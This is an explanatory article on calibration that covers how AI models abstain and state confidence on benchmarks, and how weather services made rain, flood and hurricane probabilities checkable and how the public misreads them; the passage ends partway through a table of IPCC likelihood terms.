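The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. But it improved every score when the question stated a penalty. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question.

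The best reply to the proposal is *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained because the added line gave them that option, and the threshold had little effect.

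Without the added line, some models' choices didn't fit any fixed level of confidence. A model might decline a question when the threshold was 50% and answer it when the threshold was 90%. In the worst case, a model was inconsistent in this way on 40% of questions. Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves and only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

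These models are much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold. Moon's results show that a high rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence of good judgment, and that a tester has to vary the threshold to find out whether a model is using it. They don't refute the idea that grading should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users hardly ever put a confidence threshold in their questions. A model could therefore follow the rule perfectly in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation.

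#### Have benchmarks adopted it?

The 2026 paper found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks still graded answers as simply right or wrong. Some testers instead subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, and Anthropic reported such a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6. With this penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This is an improvement on a threshold of zero, but 50% is too lenient for questions about the load limit of an elevator, for example.

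### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, uses the same penalty. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. The tested model has no web access and is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

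Another AI model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen a lot since then, despite the removal of questions that had become too easy. On the version that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

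The "hallucination rate" published beside these scores is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be far higher than the share of all questions the model gets wrong. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score of 46 means it answered 68 − 46 = 22% incorrectly. It gave partly correct answers to the remaining 10% or declined to answer them. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

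Gemini 4 Carbon behaves quite differently, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table compares the two models and shows what they would have scored with other penalties. All figures are rounded after the calculations.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
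| Incorrect | 22% | 5% |
| Partly correct or declined | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (threshold 50%) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (threshold 75%) | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong. Fable 5.1 scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 35%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1 at higher penalties, because it might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned them.

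### How accurate are stated percentages?

Declining to answer is a crude signal of uncertainty. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state their confidence in every answer as a percentage. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and asked every model each one three times. A quarter of the questions were calculations, and a quarter were puzzles about physical objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter asked for exact words from well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

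Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. It was one of the newest models in the test, and nearly all its stated percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%.

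A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, practically level with the best models. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was better at telling which answers were right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence from question to question improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating that confidence in every answer, so varying it improved the score by 0.103. One volunteer is too few to say much about people in general.

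#### Hard and easy questions

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan published in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

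Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. If confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier, so the effect needs no special explanation such as vanity.

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. As the margin widened, the models tended toward underconfidence.

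When questions got harder, overconfidence grew much less in models that reason at length before answering than in ordinary chat models. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, it grew by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, hardly lowering its confidence at all as questions got harder.

The hard-easy effect rules out a simple correction. Subtracting nine points from every stated percentage would remove the average overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions. The effect also lets a developer make a model look overconfident, underconfident or about right by choosing the questions.

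Newer models' stated confidence can still be far above or below their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models could match three short texts to their writers' ages. In the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated 88% confidence on average, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and stated 67%. The test used only three texts, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

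#### Forecasts of success on open problems

Mathematical research is a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, all of which it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave a probability for each on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs checked in the programming language Lean.

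| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures in three weeks, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Its average forecast probability of success was 61.7%, and its actual success rate was 10.3%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% every time.

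The model's ranking of the problems was much better than its percentages. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there is a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher probability. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the problems the model rated highest, but ignore the percentages.

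The researchers' method of choosing problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The model selected conjectures that it rated as likely to be solved, and such a list will include many that it rated too highly. The test left out problems that it rated as hopeless, where its forecasts may have been accurate. The results also come from one model and one field, and nine successes are not much evidence for judging a ranking. Still, a gap of 51 points is far too large to blame entirely on selection, and the hard-easy effect would lead us to expect such a gap on problems this difficult.

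### What models know and what they say

A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates any other text, so the percentage need not reflect anything the model has computed about its chance of being right. Better information about that chance often exists inside the model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer questions many times and fitted a simple formula that predicts accuracy from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right.

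The model's stated confidence corresponded to a pattern in its activations that was almost unrelated to the pattern for accuracy. Miao and Ungar measured the alignment between the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Alignment reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. If larger models behave the same way, asking for an answer and a percentage together, as ConfidenceBench does, may be a poor way to elicit the information about accuracy in a model's activations.

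#### What training does to the gap

Training after pretraining seems to make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart of the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options. These matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. In the small open models that Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about 9 percentage points higher after training on preferred answers than at the previous stage. Both findings concern the model's internal probabilities, so training can damage these as well as the confidence the model states.

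One way to improve calibration is to reward models for stating accurate confidence. One method gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated percentage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this improved the calibration of a Qwen model but didn't help it separate right answers from wrong ones. A model learns only from the percentages it tries during training, and before this training the models they examined stated less than 50% in fewer than one in twenty answers. If a model never outputs 30%, training can't show that 30% would have earned a better reward, so the model learns to move its usual high figures up or down a little. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was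 only 9.7% lower.

Their solution is to show the model a wide range of percentages before the rewards begin. They let it attempt each question 50 times and label each attempt with a percentage halfway between its success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if correct and 0% if incorrect. If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts (40%), they label the correct solutions 70% and the incorrect ones 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples from across the range, learning the reasoning only from correct solutions but the percentages from all of them. With this preparation, five reward methods produced better calibration and better separation of right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

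#### How far other methods help

Miao and Ungar tried a method that does not require retraining the model. Their system reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then adjusts the activations so that the model states a matching percentage. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the activations, so only the developer could use it on a closed model such as ChatGPT.

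A model's wording could also be matched to its internal confidence, but this wouldn't guarantee accuracy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive models sounded with three measures of internal confidence, based on the probabilities of the words a model chose, its internal states, and whether it repeated the same step when asked to continue again. Training models to reason did not by itself bring their wording closer to these measures, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed.

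The measures of internal confidence also disagreed with one another and could be badly wrong. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of competition math problems and 11% of the expert questions in a set called Humanity's Last Exam. Its internal confidence on the three measures ranged from 79% to 89% on the math problems and from 61% to 82% on the exam. Even if its wording had matched any of these figures, it would still have sounded far too sure about the exam. Miao and Ungar's formula did better partly because they fitted it to a record of the model's right and wrong answers.

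Such a record may not carry over to other questions. Moon used one to convert small models' ratings of their own answers into probabilities, and had a separate program decide whether to give each answer. When the record came from the same kind of questions, this method clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon applied a record from one set of trivia questions to another set, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering the models the words "I abstain". A developer that corrects its model's percentages with such a record would have to keep checking the corrected percentages against new answers on the subjects users ask about.

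## How did weather services make probability forecasts checkable, and what did the public misread?

US weather forecasters have checked their forecast chances of rain against the weather since the 1960s. They learned to give percentages that come close to how often it then rains, but many people misunderstand what those percentages refer to.

### From Brier's score to public rain forecasts

Meteorologists discussed stating their uncertainty in numbers long before they did it routinely. The *Monthly Weather Review*, an American journal, published proposals to do this in 1906 and 1920. One obstacle was disagreement over how to grade forecasts, which had lasted more than half a century by the time Brier wrote his 1950 paper. He complained that the usual scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant issuing whatever forecast would score best instead of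 the one they believed.

Brier's score removes that temptation because it is a proper scoring rule. Under it, a forecaster with no skill does best on average by stating how often it usually rains in that place at that time of year. Meteorologists call this long-run frequency climatology, and it became the baseline forecasters have to beat.

Brier sorted 85 early trial forecasts into five groups by their stated chance of rain. It rained no more than half the time in any group, including the one with forecasts of 80% to 100%. He thought some of the early criticism of the score came from forecasters who were dismayed to learn how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

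The Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began a national program of rain probabilities in 1965. Forecasters in the western states ran trials from October 1965 to March 1966 and began issuing public forecasts in April 1966 (Diemer, 1966, *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*). Officially, "The probability of precipitation today is 30%" means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow will fall at a given point in the forecast area during the stated period (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). In practice, the point is the official rain gauge.

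The Bureau scored the western forecasts from the start. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, reported the first year's results for 43 stations, each of which issued a morning forecast for "today", "tonight" and "tomorrow". He couldn't rank the stations by Brier score alone, because a dry climate makes forecasting easier. A forecaster who always gives the local frequency of rain scores 0.09 where it rains in 10% of periods and 0.24 where it rains in 40%. Two of the western stations both scored 0.11, but one was well below the regional standard for its climate and the other was above it.

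Dickey therefore also measured how far each station improved on climatology:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of climatology).

A score of 0% means the forecaster did no better than climatology, and 100% means the forecasts were perfect. The median station scored 44% for "today", 18% for "tonight" and 8% for "tomorrow". One station in ten did worse than climatology for "tomorrow".

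### Splitting the score

Dickey already distinguished poor calibration from poor resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the distinction its standard mathematical form in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the Brier score into three parts.

Suppose a forecaster uses only three percentages over 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Calibration error | Resolution |
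|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 (10%) | 60 × (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | 60 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 2.4 |
| 40% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 20 × (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.2 | 20 × (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 20 × (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.2 | 20 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 7.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Average per day | | | 0.004 | 0.096 |

The uncertainty of the weather is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the Brier score for forecasting 30% every day. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 + 0.004 − 0.096 = 0.118, and the skill score is 1 − 0.118/0.21, or 44%. Nearly all of that skill comes from resolution. Correcting every label, so that 40% became 30% and 80% became 90%, would improve the Brier score only from 0.118 to 0.114.

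In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) examined nearly 13 million rain probabilities from the National Weather Service and two companies. In the forecasts that had skill, resolution added far more to skill than calibration error subtracted, and about ten times as much for the Weather Service.

Forecasters can also use the split to decide what to work on. Dickey advised every forecaster to keep a personal table of stated percentages and results, to expose habits such as saying 60% when 45% would be right. He warned that better resolution would require closer study of each day's weather, better computer forecasts of air circulation and more knowledge of how local rain depends on that circulation.

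Next week's weather is harder to predict than tomorrow's, so forecasts for next week must have lower resolution, but they can be just as well calibrated. A forecaster who knows less can stay closer to climatology, the long-run frequency for that place and season. If a 60% forecast for tomorrow comes true 60% of the time, a 60% forecast for next week should too, though an honest forecaster will issue fewer of them.

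### What made routine checking possible

By the 1970s, experienced forecasters were estimating probabilities well. Murphy and Robert Winkler, a statistician, published the best-known evidence in 1977. They found that when Chicago forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained about that often, across almost the whole scale. In a sample of Weather Service forecasts from the same period, they found an overall skill score of about 31%. For 2008 to 2010, Bickel and colleagues reported higher scores for forecasts one day ahead, at 47% in the cooler half of the year and 36% in the warmer half. Three days ahead, the scores were 33% and 22%.

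One of several advantages that made such results possible was that forecasters were predicting a defined event. A rain gauge shows whether 0.01 inch fell, so nobody has to argue afterwards about what the forecast meant. Even so, Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 Weather Service forecasters and found that they preferred different definitions of "precipitation" and of its probability, and often used their own instead of the official one.

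An experiment in St. Louis found a related confusion among fourteen professional forecasters. They estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The area figure should never be lower than the figure for any one gauge, because rain at a gauge is rain in the area, but it was lower on 59 of 770 occasions. On another 685, the area figure equaled the highest gauge figure, which is right only if rain never falls elsewhere in the area without also reaching that gauge. Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters must define the variable carefully before estimating a probability.

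Forecasters also learn the outcome within a day or two and repeat the exercise thousands of times. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes its field as unique in having very large sets of evaluated probability forecasts. The number of forecasts matters because chance can hide miscalibration in a small sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 20% on 40 occasions, the observed share of rainy days can still differ from 20% by up to 16 percentage points, using a 99% margin. With 5,000 such forecasts, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

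Forecasts also have to be kept before anyone can check them. Bickel and Kim (2008) found that The Weather Channel, a leading US weather broadcaster, did not archive its forecasts. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, they had to copy the forecasts from its website with a spreadsheet program at 11:30 every morning for 14 months. Earlier, meteorologists who recorded 14 months of forecasts for Oklahoma City had called public forecasts in the media a "vast data void" in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*.

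Finally, the forecasters received the results. Western stations got monthly printouts with a table comparing stated and observed frequencies, and each station could see how it compared with others in the region. AI assistants produce far more answers than any weather office produces forecasts, and developers can log them, but many answers can't be checked against a measurement the way a rain forecast can be checked against a rain gauge.

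Weather services now check their forecasts routinely. The US Weather Prediction Center, part of the Weather Service, has public verification pages, and its *Threat Score and Bias Computation* explains how it calculates some of its scores. In early 2009 the center, then called HPC, listed monthly performance charts for its rain probabilities and charts of temperature errors going back to 1972. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, has a working group on verification research whose guidance gives separate methods for yes-or-no, numerical, probabilistic and worded forecasts. WMO also designates lead centers that collect standard scores from national forecasting systems so that services can compare their models.

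### Why some forecasts had too much rain

Bickel and Kim copied forecasts daily, collecting about 169,000 for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. From April to September, its same-day forecasts averaged a 26% chance of rain, but it rained in about 18% of the periods. Meteorologists call this tendency to overstate the chance of rain a wet bias.

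Local television forecasts were sometimes worse. PRI's *Bad weather* (2008) describes a family who recorded their local stations' forecasts every day for seven months and compared them with the weather. According to a finding from this study quoted by Econlib, when a meteorologist in Kansas City gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Saying 67% on those days would have cut the average Brier penalty from 0.33 to 0.22.

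The usual explanation is that viewers blame the forecaster when they get wet after a forecast of sunshine, but hardly mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day. *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces an account by the statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel. Rose said that if the channel's rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

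Suppose a forecaster tries to minimize the Brier penalty but counts the penalty on rainy days k times, because viewers complain more about surprise rain. The forecaster does best by stating odds of rain k times as high as the true odds. A 20% forecast states odds of 1 to 4, while a true chance of 5.5% is odds of about 1 to 17. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts therefore fit a forecaster who gives the penalty on rainy days about four times as much weight as the penalty on dry days.

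But the same policy would turn a true 50% into a stated 81%, and same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were in fact well calibrated. Bickel and Kim offer a more technical explanation, based on conversations with Rose. Human forecasters at the company changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the percentages to fit. The software counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all such percentages as nearly interchangeable. This explains why the error was concentrated at the low end. The commercial incentive may have given the company little reason to fix it.

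The longer-range forecasts had a different fault. Beyond six days, forecasters rarely edited the computer's figures. For eight days ahead, the website gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, although nobody can distinguish between those probabilities so far in advance. In the nine-day forecasts, the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32% across all the stated probabilities. The eight- and nine-day forecasts had negative skill, meaning that a user would have done better with climatology, the historical frequency of rain.

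When Bickel and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from 2008 to 2010, the wet bias had mostly gone. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the warmer months were on average less than one percentage point too high, compared with about six points in the earlier study. They couldn't show why the bias had shrunk. Because the company published numbers about a defined event, outsiders could find and measure the bias, then check later whether it persisted.

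In the same data, the Weather Service had the opposite problem. Its three-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 16% chance of rain, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of this difference may come from its website, which left out chances of 0% and usually also 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0% because they reasoned that most users would. The written forecasts also left out low chances. According to *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973), forecasters had since 1966 mentioned rain in the text only when its chance reached 30%. A service that states uncertainty only above some threshold needs to tell users what an omission means.

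### Thirty percent of what?

Some meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from precipitation forecasts because surveys suggested that the public didn't understand them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, noted that nobody had checked whether people understood worded forecasts any better. They also suspected that the surveys failed to separate whether people understand "30%" from whether they know what event it refers to.

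In a questionnaire, 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, chose among four meanings for a 30% chance of precipitation. Only 39% chose the official one, precipitation at a particular point, while 56% thought the forecast meant precipitation somewhere in the area. When the forecast used words instead, "precipitation is likely today", 28% identified the event correctly. The difference between 39% and 28% could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that words are clearer.

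Participants misread the number itself much less often. Asked about an 80% chance of rain, 90% of them picked a correct equivalent, even when it was phrased as a 20% chance of no rain. Two-thirds found a numerical forecast more useful than the alternatives, and about a quarter preferred words. Murphy and colleagues concluded that forecasters should keep the percentages and explain the event they refer to. Their sample was small and educated, so the exact shares may not apply to the general public.

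For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people on the streets of five cities in 2002 which of three readings of a 30% chance of rain was most appropriate: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. In New York, where the media had used rain probabilities since 1965, about two-thirds chose "days", the standard reading. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, people most often chose "time", and more people called "days" the worst reading than either alternative. Some respondents gave other readings, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

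Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the misreading on a missing reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. In their medical example, a psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five out of every ten patients would have one. Many patients understood the number but applied it to their own sexual encounters, thinking that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of them.

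The two studies asked about different parts of the definition. Murphy and colleagues tested whether people knew where the rain had to fall, and Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether they knew that the percentage meant the share of similar days with rain. A New Yorker who chose "days" could still wrongly think that rain anywhere in the city would count, so neither 39% nor two-thirds measures how many people fully understand a rain forecast. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) later reported that about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means.

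People who had lived with rain probabilities for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer, "days" (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations sometimes made matters worse. The Dutch weather service's website described the percentage as the meteorologist's degree of certainty, then gave a table in which 30% to 70% meant rain "in some places". In Italy, according to a meteorologist there, journalists turned percentages into a forecast of rain or no rain.

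It is less clear how much harm these misreadings do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average threshold was 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". The last two groups would be expected to set lower thresholds, because they think rain is certain to fall at some point or somewhere. But the differences are small, and someone with the wrong definition would usually make the same decision as someone with the right one.

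### Do the numbers improve decisions?

In experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and Jared LeClerc tested how people use forecasts to make decisions. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw the probability of freezing, and some received advice on whether to salt.

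To see why the probability helps, suppose salting costs $1,000 and the penalty for icy roads is $6,000. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. The manager can't tell from a forecast low of 34°F, just above freezing, whether the chance is that high. It could be 10% if the forecast is precise and 40% if it is rough.

Participants who saw the probability made better decisions overall. They salted roads more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecasts more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on it, and seeing the probability reduced this reluctance. LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that such results go against much of the earlier psychology research, which implied that people without training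 reason badly with probabilities. That work mostly compared people's choices with a mathematical ideal, while Joslyn and LeClerc compared people who had the probabilities with people who did not, which is the comparison a forecaster needs when deciding whether to publish them.

These results are compatible with the surveys. The manager in the game knows that the percentage refers to freezing on the company's roads that night, whereas someone listening to a rain forecast has to guess what event it refers to. Murphy and colleagues had already found that people handle the number well. The game was also simpler than real life, with fixed costs and one decision repeated many times. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, considered it an open question whether everyone benefits equally, and examined how much cognitive and demographic differences matter.

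### The Grand Forks flood

In the spring of 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, prepared for a flood on the Red River. The Weather Service had forecast in February that the river would crest at 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow and at 49 feet with an average amount. Residents focused on 49 feet. The levees could hold about 51 feet, and the city had come through a flood of almost exactly 49 feet in 1979. The Weather Service did not raise its forecast substantially until the final days. The river reached 54 feet, water poured over the levees, and most of the city's roughly 50,000 people had to leave.

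The Weather Service's more serious failure was giving no range around its figure, since a five-foot miss two months ahead is not especially bad. Silver later estimated from its past forecasts that the margin of error was about nine feet in either direction, which implied a 35% chance that the river would top the levees. If errors follow a bell curve and nine out of ten are smaller than nine feet, their standard deviation is about 5.5 feet. The levees were two feet, or 0.37 standard deviations, above the forecast, so the river would top them about 36% of the time.

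"A crest of 49 feet" and "a one in three chance of flooding the city" could therefore describe the same forecast. The crest figure suggests a two-foot margin of safety. Stating the chance of flooding would have given residents a reason to buy flood insurance or raise the levees further, though nobody can be sure how many would have done so. The two February figures assumed two particular amounts of future rain and snow and didn't account for any other source of uncertainty. They may have added to the false comfort because they looked like the ends of a range.

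The 35% is also less well supported than a rain probability. Forecasters can check thousands of rain forecasts a year, but floods near the record are rare, and forecast errors from ordinary years may be a poor guide to the errors in such floods. The Weather Service now issues long-range river outlooks that give the chance of a river exceeding particular levels, which residents can compare directly with the height of a levee.

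### The hurricane cone

Curry reports that Max Mayfield, who led the US National Hurricane Center when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, told Silver, "No forecast is complete without some description of that uncertainty." The center's best-known description of uncertainty is a white cone that starts at a storm's current position and widens along its predicted path. Television stations and websites show it whenever a hurricane approaches the United States.

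To build the cone, forecasters mark where they expect the center of the storm to be at set times over the next five days. They draw a circle around each position and join the circles. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in official forecasts made that far ahead over the previous five years. In recent Atlantic seasons, the radius has been about 40 nautical miles one day ahead and about 200 five days ahead.

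So at any given time, the storm's center has about a one in three chance of being outside its circle. The cone also covers only the center, and hurricane winds, flooding rain and storm surge can extend far beyond it. Many people nevertheless read the cone's edge as the limit of danger. Others think the widening shape means that the storm will grow, and some look mainly at the line down the middle. In 2004, that line pointed toward Tampa Bay as Hurricane Charley approached Florida, but the storm turned and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. The turn surprised many residents, even though the area had been inside the cone and under a hurricane warning.

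The cone also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast for a particular storm is. Its circles are based on the accuracy of the center's past forecasts and are the same for every storm in an ocean basin during a season. A hurricane on a steady, predictable course therefore gets the same cone as one that could turn either way, provided that they move at the same speed and in the same direction. In the terms used for AI answers, the cone is a performance record that looks like answer-level confidence.

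The Hurricane Center has changed the graphic without changing that principle. It recalculates the circles every year, so the cone narrows as forecasts improve. A narrower cone fairly reflects better forecasts, but it leaves more people who may still be in danger outside its edge. In August 2024, the center introduced an experimental version that shows hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. The standard graphic had shown only the coastal ones. In 2025, it added hatching for places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. These additions show some of the expected danger, including in places far outside the cone.

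The center also publishes maps showing each location's chance of tropical storm or hurricane strength winds within five days. Like a rain probability, this figure refers to a defined event at a particular place, so residents can apply it to their own town and forecasters can check it afterwards.

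## Can words such as "likely" be given fixed meanings?

Weather services publish percentages, but the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, mostly uses words such as "likely" and defines them numerically in a table. The table sets what IPCC authors should mean by each word, but experiments have found that many readers still interpret the words in their own way. The experiments also found that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

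### The IPCC's two scales

In the IPCC's first two assessments, each team of authors described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed a common scale in 2000, in guidance for the third assessment. It had five levels of confidence, each defined by a range of probabilities, so "high confidence" meant a 67% to 95% chance that a statement was true. The working group on physical science instead used a scale of likelihood, on which "likely" meant a 66% to 90% chance.

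The 2005 guidance for the fourth assessment offered authors both the confidence and likelihood scales and kept numbers on each. "High confidence" now meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "likely" meant a probability above 66%. With two such similar scales, the working groups took different approaches. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the physical science group mostly used likelihood, and the climate impacts group used both likelihood and confidence. The group on cutting emissions described the amount of evidence and agreement in words.

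The rules still in use come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which removed the numbers from the confidence scale and kept them for likelihood.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
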